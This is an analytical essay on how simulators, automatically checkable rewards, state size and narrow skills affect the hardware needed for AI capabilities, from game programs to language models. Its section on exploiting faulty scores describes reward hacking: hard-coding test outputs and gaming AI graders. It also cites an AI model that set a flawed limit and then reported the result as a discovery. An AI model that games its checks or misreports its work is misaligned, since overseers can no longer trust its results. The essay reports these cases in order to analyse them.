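Poker has both chance and hidden cards. Carnegie Mellon University says preparing Libratus took about 15 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core working for one hour), while preparing Pluribus took 12,400. The computation fell 1,200-fold in two years, far more than better chips could explain, even though Pluribus played the harder six-player game. Brown and Sandholm estimate in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.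 During play, Pluribus used 28 cores, compared with 1,400 for Libratus.

Pluribus depended heavily on exact simulation. After each practice hand, the program went back to every decision one player had made and played out the alternatives. It then raised the probability of actions that would have earned more. It could do this because it had the exact rules and the strategies of all six players, all of them copies of itself. In real play it looked only a few moves ahead. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it assumed that beyond that point each player would follow one of four strategies: the basic one, or a version that folded, called or raised more often.

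Poker hides relatively little information, though. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, so a program can consider them all. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judged existing search methods unworkable for the game. Their program, DeepNash, learned by self-play (games against itself) and chose its moves without search. It trained on about 5.5 billion games (7.21 million steps of 768 games each) and reached third place on the main online Stratego platform.

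Three years later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) described Ataraxos, a program much stronger than DeepNash and much cheaper to train. It beat the most successful Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Its main training run used 163 million games and about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute. That run took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and training a second network took four days on four of them. The total is about 3,100 chip-hours, which fits the paper's stated cost of a few thousand dollars.

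This saving came partly from better learning, since Ataraxos needed only a thirtieth as many games. It also came from a simulator that the team wrote to run on graphics chips, with a target of about 10 million moves a second. At that speed, it would simulate the main run's 208 billion steps in less than six hours. If each step took one second, as a quick physical action might, the same steps would take 6,600 years.

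Ataraxos also restored search. Its second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible moves from many such guesses. The network learned to do this from self-play games, which record the true pieces. Ataraxos therefore needed a learned substitute only for the hidden pieces, and computed everything else from the rules. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, used a related approach for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of up to about a million positions consistent with its observations and examines a few hundred of them in depth. Running on only three processor threads, it plays better than the top-ranked human.

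Generals.io adds simultaneous moves and games that can last hundreds of turns. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of only 15 million parameters for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The network picks its moves without looking ahead, so it needed the simulator only for training. A simulator can therefore help to make a small program even if that program doesn't use it during play.

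Diplomacy is different because its seven players negotiate in ordinary language before they move. The rules for armies and fleets are exact, but no rule determines whether Italy will believe a promise from Austria. Meta's program Cicero reached human level in 2022. Meta says it trained Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model on internet text and more than 40,000 human games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages and combined these inferences with planning.

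So programs could handle hidden information, chance and simultaneous moves with little computing power, as long as they could simulate the rest of the game exactly. The need to cooperate was not an obstacle in itself either, since Sokota and colleagues set new records in Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game, with programs that learned alongside copies of themselves. But Cicero needed a model of how people talk and respond, and nothing in self-play from the rules alone would lead a program to use English.

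Cicero is the only case with free language in this natural experiment, and it changed several things at once. It needed vocabulary and general knowledge as well as a substitute for a simulator of people. Its dialogue model was 180 times the size of the Generals.io network, but at two bytes per parameter it would occupy 5.4 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory on a high-end gaming card. Cicero was also a first success, like Libratus, and the first programs to succeed usually use more hardware than necessary.

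### Simulators for other kinds of work

In 2018 Quanta Magazine asked researchers whether AlphaZero's methods would spread beyond games. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, replied that all these results had come from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. That still describes the superhuman game programs well, but other fields vary greatly in how accurately a computer can simulate them.

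Outside games, software comes closest to having an exact simulator. A computer can save the complete state of a machine, run a modified program on it, observe exactly what happens and restore the saved state. An AI system that writes code can therefore find out what a function does by running it, instead of storing the answer in its parameters. Automatic tests can often score the result. But running a large project's tests can take minutes, while the simulator for Generals.io computes 42.8 million turns a second on one chip. A copy of a machine also doesn't reproduce its customers, other companies' servers or attackers.

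AlphaZero's method needs more than an exact simulator. When a language model writes, the next state is perfectly predictable because it is the old text plus the new word. Yet the kind of tree search used in Go has not carried over to language models, and Jang suggests two reasons. First, the search formula relies on counting how often the program has tried each move, but language allows so many continuations that a program will almost never try the same line of thought twice. Second, a half-finished argument is much harder to judge than a half-finished game of Go. Jang does not rule out that some other form of lookahead will work.

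Robot simulators get basic physics right but have trouble with touch. Finn's example was screwing the cap on a bottle, which depends on details of friction and contact that simulations missed. Developers can compensate by training on many inaccurate simulators at once, but this can take a lot of compute. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI randomly varied simulated properties such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the real hand would resemble one more variation. The program worked on the real hand, but it needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to handle one object.

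In biology, the underlying physics is well understood but very slow to compute. A standard simulation of a protein moves its atoms forward by about two femtoseconds at a time, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. A living cell contains millions of proteins, and nobody can simulate a whole cell in such detail. Most questions therefore require laboratory experiments, in which a single step can take days. Some people fear that a small computer might be enough to design a pathogen, but the computer could not replace those experiments with self-play.

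A program can sometimes predict the outcome of a process without simulating it. In 2018 some researchers hoped to treat protein folding as a game in which a program would try to beat its own best score. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved much of the problem in 2020 by learning instead from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out during the previous decades. Its network has fewer than 100 million parameters, so the lack of a fast simulator did not make the finished model large. But its developers could not have trained it without those decades of experiments.

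For human behaviour, the best simulators are themselves language models. Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. It matched their answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. That is impressive for single answers, but a negotiation or a fraud consists of many exchanges, each depending on the one before.

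### Errors over many steps

An inexact simulator becomes less reliable the further ahead a program looks. If each predicted step is right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, the probability that *n* steps are all right is *q*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300, the length of a long game of Go. A chess program also makes errors in judging the last position in a line, but it always computes correctly which position the moves lead to.

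Planning makes the problem worse, because a program that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick the one the simulator overestimates most. If 100 plans are equally good and the simulator's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will on average be about 25 points too high. Considering more plans increases this bias. A stronger search can therefore make decisions worse if it finds flaws in the simulator faster than it finds good plans.

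A robot can keep errors from building up by planning a few steps, carrying out the first, looking at what happened and planning again. This works less well when the first step is irreversible or its benefits appear only much later.

A program can also predict in less detail. Jang points out that nobody can foresee the exact arrangement of a Go board 100 moves ahead, yet a network can often predict who will win. Likewise, a forecaster can tell where a hurricane is going without knowing the wind speed at every point. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, applies the idea to a robot finding its way through an unfamiliar building. The robot estimates how likely each unexplored opening is to lead to the goal, then searches over the order in which to try them, without simulating each step or the colour of the floor tiles. In simulated university buildings, the robot reached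 its goal much sooner this way than with a planner that treated all unknown space as empty. But people chose that simplified description for one task, and Stein notes that it would be useless for washing dishes.

### Simulators that a program learns

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta in 2018 that a perfect model of an environment is hugely different from a learned estimate of it, especially when reality is complex. A year later, DeepMind narrowed that difference for games with MuZero, which plans using a learned model (Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, 2020).

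MuZero searches much like AlphaZero, but it looks ahead with a learned model instead of the game's rules. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and a possible move, and outputs a new list and any immediate reward. A third takes a list and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the final result. In training, the program applies the second network five times in a row, following moves from a real game, and compares its predictions with what happened. The lists don't have to describe the board, so they can leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of move.

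The method equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, so a program can plan well without being given exact rules. In Go, the learned simulator still worked well when the program searched for about a hundred times as long as it had in training. Across 57 Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly and soon stopped helping. The paper suggests that a less accurate model may be the reason.

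However, MuZero replaced only one of the two uses of a simulator. It learned to look ahead without the rules, but it still trained on games played with the real Go rules and Atari programs. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames for each game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A method that needs this much experience can learn the rules of a game that a computer can run quickly, but it would be impractical for learning chemistry in a laboratory.

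Newer systems, called world models, learn from recordings instead. Hafner and colleagues, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), trained one on about 2,500 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. Their program, Dreamer 4, then practised inside the learned model without playing the real game. Afterwards it could find diamonds, a task that takes a player more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates scenes that a user can walk through and that stay consistent for a few minutes. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that can produce events that are rarely recorded, such as a tornado. These systems weaken the claim that practice in simulation is possible only where people can write down the rules.

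A learned simulator takes a lot of compute to run, though. Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft has two billion parameters and produces about 20 frames a second on one H100. The hand-written simulator for Generals.io is about two million times faster on a similar chip. That ratio overstates how much learning a simulator slows it down, because Minecraft is a far richer game and the Generals.io speed comes from running 262,144 games at once. Even so, at 20 steps a second, the 208 billion steps that Ataraxos used would take more than 300 years.

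Robots also need a lot of computation to plan. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a world model on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories could then use the model to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. Choosing each short movement took 16 seconds on a gaming graphics card, compared with about four minutes for a version using Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. V-JEPA 2 avoids much of that computation because it predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel.

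So a missing simulator probably adds more to the computing needed to create a system than to the computing needed to run it. Developers can use a slow world model during training and leave it out of the finished product, just as the Generals.io network plays without its simulator. They can also share a world model so that newcomers don't have to repeat the original training, as Meta did when it released V-JEPA 2 for anyone to download. A system that must plan in unfamiliar situations has less room to reduce its computing needs, because it has to keep the world model and run it before every decision.

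## Rewards that can be checked automatically

A simulator gives a game program as much practice as its developers can pay for, but the program also needs a score to learn from. Games provide an unusually good one. A few lines of code can apply the rules of chess or Go to a finished game and determine who won. The result is exact and indisputable, takes almost no computation, and is available as soon as the game ends. Winning is also the program's whole purpose, so even a strange way of winning is what its developers wanted.

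Eric Jang points out that Go has no local reward for a good move, so a program may play 300 moves and get a single result for all of them. AlphaGo Zero made up for this with search, which gave its network a better target at every move. Self-play also helps because the program's copy improves along with it, so the games stay even and the program wins about half of them. Each result of an even contest carries one bit of information, the most a win or a loss can carry. If the program won only one game in a hundred, each result would carry about 0.08 bits on average.

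A score this good lets developers improve a small program through practice alone, without paying anyone to judge its work. Premise 3 of the argument from games is that general capabilities resemble games in whatever allowed hardware needs to fall. Its truth therefore depends partly on how much other work can be scored this well.

### How a language model learns from a score

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program can compute reliably without human judgement. Developers use these rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a popular version that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each round goes as follows.

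1. The model receives a maths question with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program gives each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training compares each score with the group's average. An answer with score *r* gets an advantage of (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the group's mean score and *s* is the standard deviation.
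5. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Later in training, the model gets seven of eight right. Each right answer now gets only 0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. Training pushes hardest on whichever outcome is rarer. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

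A language model working on maths has no equally matched opponent. If it solves a question in 1% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers in a group of eight are wrong. Developers therefore have to find questions of the right difficulty and replace them as the model improves.

Each score also applies to a lot of text. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, notes that simple reinforcement learning must identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. If the model makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes that mistake more likely too. Such accidents tend to cancel out, but only over a great many attempts, which developers can run only because scoring each one takes so few resources.

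A checker is also useful after training. If a small model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, sixty attempts will include at least one solution 95% of the time. The checker can then pick out the solution. Without it, somebody would have to work out which of the sixty answers is right. Sixty attempts by a model with 3 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one attempt of the same length by a model with 180 billion, but they need only a sixtieth of the memory. A small computer can therefore make up for limited memory by taking more time, as a chess program does when it searches. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that makes a mistake once will probably repeat it, so the actual gain is smaller.

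### Proofs and programs

Mathematics has become the field most like a game. Lean, a proof assistant, lets people and AI systems write proofs in a formal language, and its small core checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The "position" at any point in a proof is the list of statements still to prove, and a "move" is a proof step. Lean computes the position that each move leads to, and the "game" is won when the list is empty. Lean therefore simulates the game as well as scoring it. Unlike in Go, the number of possible moves is unlimited.

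Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement. This is usually easy for famous conjectures. For example, stating the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, takes only a few lines in Lean's main library.

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that it came via Anthropic's model Claude. Because Lean checks every step, people can accept such a proof without trusting the model that wrote it or following its reasoning.

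Other mathematical tests are simpler to score, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

These results show how quickly AI can improve where scores are exact, but they come from large models running in data centres. An ordinary computer can check a proof that took far more computing power to find. Chess AI was at a similar stage when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, since it had proven its ability on a big machine but its hardware needs had yet to fall. Whether the hardware needs of AI for mathematics will fall in the same way depends on how small a model can be and still reason well.

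Automatic scoring works somewhat less well for software. Tests can establish that a program gives the right output only in the cases somebody thought to include, and they don't measure whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code. *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure that quality by assessing whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest part in June. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a revised version. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that models are also improving quickly on work that ordinary tests can't fully score.

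The best model for mathematics is not always the best for software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's capability index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The difference is small and may only reflect what each company emphasised in training, but it is a reason not to treat checkable tasks as a single skill.

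### A small model that reasons well

The best evidence that checkable skills can fit into small models comes from *VibeThinker-3B* (2026). Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Sina Weibo trained a model with 3 billion parameters, which takes up about six gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. On several tests, it came close to the scores of models more than 200 times its size. The table gives percentages from the paper.

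| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | GLM-5 (744 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, school competition maths | 94.3 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025, harder competition maths | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad-level maths | 76.4 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
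| OJBench, harder programming | 38.6 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |

Memorised test questions can't easily explain these scores. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, shortly before the paper came out. It passed all the hidden tests on 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The contests covered only short puzzles, and all the programs were in Python.

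The paper bases its Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis on these results. The hypothesis is that verifiable reasoning consists mostly of searching, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A small number of parameters can hold these procedures because the model reuses them across problems. Broad knowledge takes more parameters because facts about medieval law don't help with facts about enzymes, so the model has to store both. On this view, the hardware needs of reasoning will fall as those of game-playing did, while broad knowledge will continue to need large models.

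The idea is older than the paper. *AI in 2025 gestalt*, a review of the field on the forum LessWrong, calls it the "cognitive core" hypothesis and describes it as increasingly plausible. The review also treats as a serious possibility the rival view that general reasoning is a collection of rules of thumb that works only when combined with a great deal of memorised material. If the rival view is right, a small model may do well on competition problems, because they require a limited set of techniques, but badly on new kinds of problems.

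VibeThinker's scores support the hypothesis less well than the paper suggests. The model trails Gemini 3 Pro by 22 points on GPQA-Diamond, which the paper attributes to missing knowledge, but it also trails by 20 points on OJBench, where a program can check every answer. On the easier maths tests, the best models all score near 100%, which leaves little room for a larger model to show an advantage. Reasoning may therefore compress well only up to a certain difficulty.

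VibeThinker's size only partly explains its low science score. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored 76.2 on GPQA-Diamond, six points more than VibeThinker. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9, about the same as DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. VibeThinker's training concentrated on maths and code, and a different mix would probably have raised its science score.

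The model can also make up for its small size by working longer. In one procedure, it writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five important claims from each and tries to refute them. Each solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a single failed claim reduces the weight to 0.33. The model then gives the answer with the largest total weight. This raised its HMMT score from 89.3 to 95.4, removing more than half of the remaining errors, but removed only about a tenth on GPQA-Diamond. Working longer seems to help much less when the model lacks a fact, which supports the hypothesis better than the raw scores do.

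### What the small model owed to larger ones

Xu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model that Alibaba had already trained on text and code, whereas AlphaZero started from scratch. They collected questions with reliable answers or tests, and rewrote them to produce many more. Stronger models, which the paper does not name, then answered each new question several times, and the team used the most common answer as the answer key. The team trained the small model to imitate the stronger models' full chains of reasoning, after removing chains that led to wrong answers or to code that failed.

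The team trained the small model first on the whole collection, then mainly on long examples and on questions that the team's previous model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had got wrong at least six times out of eight. During this training the team saved several versions of the model, chose the ones that found the widest range of valid solutions in each subject, and merged their parameters.

The team next used reinforcement learning to train the model on maths, then code, then science. They dropped questions that the model always or never got right, and gave the most weight to those it got right about half the time. This recreates the even odds that self-play provides automatically. In a later round of maths training, shorter correct answers earned up to 1.2 points and longer ones as little as 0.8, while wrong answers still earned nothing. This discouraged unnecessarily long answers. The team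 then collected the best solutions from each stage and trained a single model on them, before a final round of training in following instructions.

Even with automatic checkers, VibeThinker needed larger models. A small model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from its scores, and VibeThinker became good enough to benefit from practice by imitating stronger models. Like Stockfish's neural network, it is therefore better evidence that a capability can eventually run on small hardware than that someone could create it with little compute.

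The 3-billion-parameter model still arrived impressively quickly. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the best models in the world in late 2025, and about seven months later the smaller model did as well or nearly as well on some of the same maths tests. In chess, it took twelve years to get from Deep Blue to a phone program of about the same strength.

### Work that is slow or costly to score

Many valuable tasks have no checker like Lean. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such task, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

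At first, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of judgements that the researchers were not confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. In chess, the rules determine whether a position is checkmate, so people agree about it without discussion.

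The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

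Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. Even so, the two models' strength in other work evidently gave them little skill at this task.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both results, but each score would take longer to produce. At ten minutes per proposal, comparing two takes 20 minutes, so 163 million comparisons, the number of games in the main training run of the Stratego program Ataraxos, would take about 27,000 working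 years.

Developers can look for a substitute that is easier to measure. *TastyBench* ranks research papers by how quickly they gather citations, which a program can count. But citations measure popularity as well as quality, and a model trained to maximise them might learn to propose whatever is fashionable. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gives models the literature up to 2025 and measures how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models often chose the same topics and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. This mismatch could mean the models had original ideas, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the human ones in expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. Similarity to later papers is therefore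 a reasonably good score, but developers have to wait a year for those papers to be published.

In biology, predictions can often be scored exactly, but the laboratory work this requires is expensive. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Each result required laboratory work, so a developer can't simply obtain a million more. Old results are more useful when a laboratory has already made thousands of similar measurements, such as the stability of many proteins, because a program can hide some of them from a model and use them to check its predictions.

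Longer office work combines several of these problems. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and did better on well-defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A test that only checked whether the code ran would not have caught the error. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November, and none of the six models met the employee standard.

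Advice and strategy are even harder to check automatically. If someone takes a model's advice to change careers, the outcome may take ten years to appear, and nobody can repeat those years with different advice to compare. A user's rating is available immediately, but it reflects how pleasant the advice was to hear as well as how good it was. A political campaign has a clear result, but a strategist gets only a few such results in a lifetime, and the voters are different each time. An exact score is still useful when people are involved. In the game of Diplomacy, for example, Cicero's developers could at least measure whether it won, whereas most dealings between people have no agreed scoring system.

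Even without a checker, a skill may not need large hardware. Distillation trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, and it doesn't require a score. If a large model becomes a good strategist, a small one may be able to copy much of what it does. The lack of a checker mainly makes it harder to produce the first good strategist and to improve a small copy beyond the original through practice. It also makes a bad copy harder to detect.

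### Learning to exploit a faulty score

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable if it scored well, regardless of why it did. Suppose a programming task comes with ten tests. A model could solve the problem, or it could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both programs pass and get the same advantage. If the model initially writes the second kind twice as often as the first, and training removes failing programs without favouring either kind, about two thirds of the remaining programs will have hard-coded outputs.

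A checker's mistakes do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the answers rewarded in training will be wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of them will be. A checker that works well on ordinary problems can therefore fail on the hardest ones, where the model rarely succeeds but has to learn new abilities. Games and formal proofs avoid this problem because their checkers make almost no mistakes.

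Even in competition maths, Xu and colleagues found that a rule-based program could misjudge complicated answers on IMO-AnswerBench, so they used a language model to help with the marking. For open-ended requests, they trained VibeThinker on scores from another model that judged helpfulness and coherence. This is inexpensive and covers almost any task, but the trained model can learn to raise its scores without improving its answers, just as a planner can find plans that a learned simulator overrates.

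Current models show signs of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to do what the user wanted, and seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on user complaints, and it doesn't establish what in the training caused the behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that does this is not necessarily cheating, but it is better placed to find ways to score highly without doing good work.

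Developers can reduce the hardware a skill requires only if they can measure that skill. A small model trained hard on a faulty score may equal a large one on the benchmark but be much worse at the job. Claims that a small model "matches" a large one therefore deserve more confidence when the score comes from a proof or a hidden test than when it comes from another model's rating.

### Dangerous skills with a reliable score

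The hardware needed for one dangerous ability could fall as it did for board games, even if the hardware needed for general AI does not. A harmful system doesn't have to give good career advice or choose promising research projects. If the skill it needs is narrow and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, developers could train a small model for it much as VibeThinker was trained.

Finding flaws in software is the clearest example. A suspected flaw is either real or not, and testing it usually takes only a copy of the software, so scoring is nearly as easy and exact as in a game. Large models have improved very quickly at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws, so the test can no longer measure further progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can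 download, is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. This short delay is evidence that the ability spreads quickly, but the best open-weight models are still very large, so it does not show that the ability fits on small hardware.

A skill can also be broad even when it can be scored exactly. Real software runs to millions of lines in many languages, and a flaw may depend on how distant parts of the code interact. Finding one can take broad technical knowledge and a long investigation using other programs. VibeThinker has no training in using tools, and when one user informally tried it on a set of known flaws, it found none. A model of the same size with different training might do better, but success in programming contests evidently doesn't automatically carry over to finding flaws in real software.

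Defenders can run the same model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, so the danger is greatest for software that nobody maintains or that its owners are slow to update.

Developers would find pathogen designs much harder to score than work in software. Only laboratory experiments can establish that a new design works, and they are slow, costly and leave traces that others may notice. Considering scoring alone, dangerous abilities in software should therefore need little hardware sooner than those in biology. A limit on computing power that is adequate for biology could be far too loose for software.

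## Small positions and single skills compared with open-ended work

Simulators and automatic scores mainly affect how easily developers can train a program. Two other properties of games, small positions and the need for only one skill, have more effect on how large the finished program must be. An assistant that reviews contracts, debugs software and plans experiments must take in far more information, and its developers can't know in advance which skill the next request will need.

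### How much information a position holds

Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Giving each one its own binary label takes 149 bits (log2(4.8 × 10^44) ≈ 148.4), or less than 19 bytes. Go has about 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions, which takes 566 bits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) uses a larger estimate of about 10^172 states, which is roughly the number of ways to leave each of the 361 points empty or put a black or white stone on it, legal or not. The larger estimate adds only about seven bits.

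A document of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a short novel. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token in the document takes 16.6 bits to encode, and the whole document takes about 1.7 million. That is about 2,900 times as many bits as a Go position takes and 11,000 times as many as a chess position.

This raw figure overstates the useful content, because almost all sequences of 100,000 tokens are gibberish. A good language model predicts ordinary text well enough to compress it to about three bits per token. The document then shrinks to about 300,000 bits, the equivalent of 530 Go positions. Most of those bits don't matter for any one task. For example, a single clause may determine whether a lease allows a dog, although someone has to search the lease to find it.

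A task with a larger state is not necessarily harder. A spreadsheet with a million numbers has a much larger state than a Go board, yet a phone can sort it in less than a second.

In another way, the figure understates the difference. A chess position contains everything needed to choose the best move, apart from a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has already moved. A program that advises a tenant on a lease also needs to know the housing law that applies and what the landlord meant by "small pets", neither of which is in the lease. It has to get that information from its parameters, from other documents or by asking.

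### What a large state costs

A transformer processes each token in a text using the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing those earlier tokens, it stores a list of numbers for each of them in every layer. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, this comes to 328 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token document would take 33 gigabytes. That is about 160,000 times the size of the document and more than a high-end gaming card can hold. The parameters take another 140 gigabytes.

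The amount of arithmetic also grows with the length of the document. Applying this model's parameters to one token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, and comparing that token with 100,000 earlier ones takes another 2.6 × 10^11. Making a document ten times as long multiplies the memory needed by ten and the number of comparisons by a hundred. Reading the whole 100,000-token document once takes about 2.7 × 10^16 operations, enough for AlphaZero's chess network to evaluate nearly eight million positions.

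Stockfish gains more than a transformer does from keeping earlier results, because most chess moves require only a small update to them. If someone changes a word near the start of a document, the transformer has to recompute its results for every later token.

Developers can cut this memory use considerably. In some models, most layers use only the most recent tokens. If five out of every six layers in the example used only the last 1,000 tokens, the stored numbers would take about 6 gigabytes instead of 33. A program can also save notes on a text and discard the original. Large states therefore raise the hardware needs of general systems, but they are a fairly weak reason to expect those needs to stay high.

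### One skill per network

AlphaZero used one fairly general method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Each network had one skill and no way to use it elsewhere. The chess network, for example, couldn't represent a Go position because its input had only 64 squares, and its output listed only chess moves.

A narrow network can be small because it doesn't have to represent anything outside its game. At 100 megabytes each, a gaming card could hold 240 superhuman game networks and a one-terabyte disk could hold 10,000. But to build a general system from narrow networks and a program that chooses among them, somebody would first have to train every specialist, and many jobs don't divide neatly into skills for which a network has already been trained. Planning a clinical trial takes statistics, medicine, law and a sense of how patients behave, and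 a decision about one affects the others.

However, a system can use the same skill for many tasks, just as a carpenter makes many kinds of furniture with the same few tools. If most intellectual work relies on a limited set of shared skills, the size of a general system will grow much more slowly than the number of tasks it can do.

### Large gaps behind a high rating

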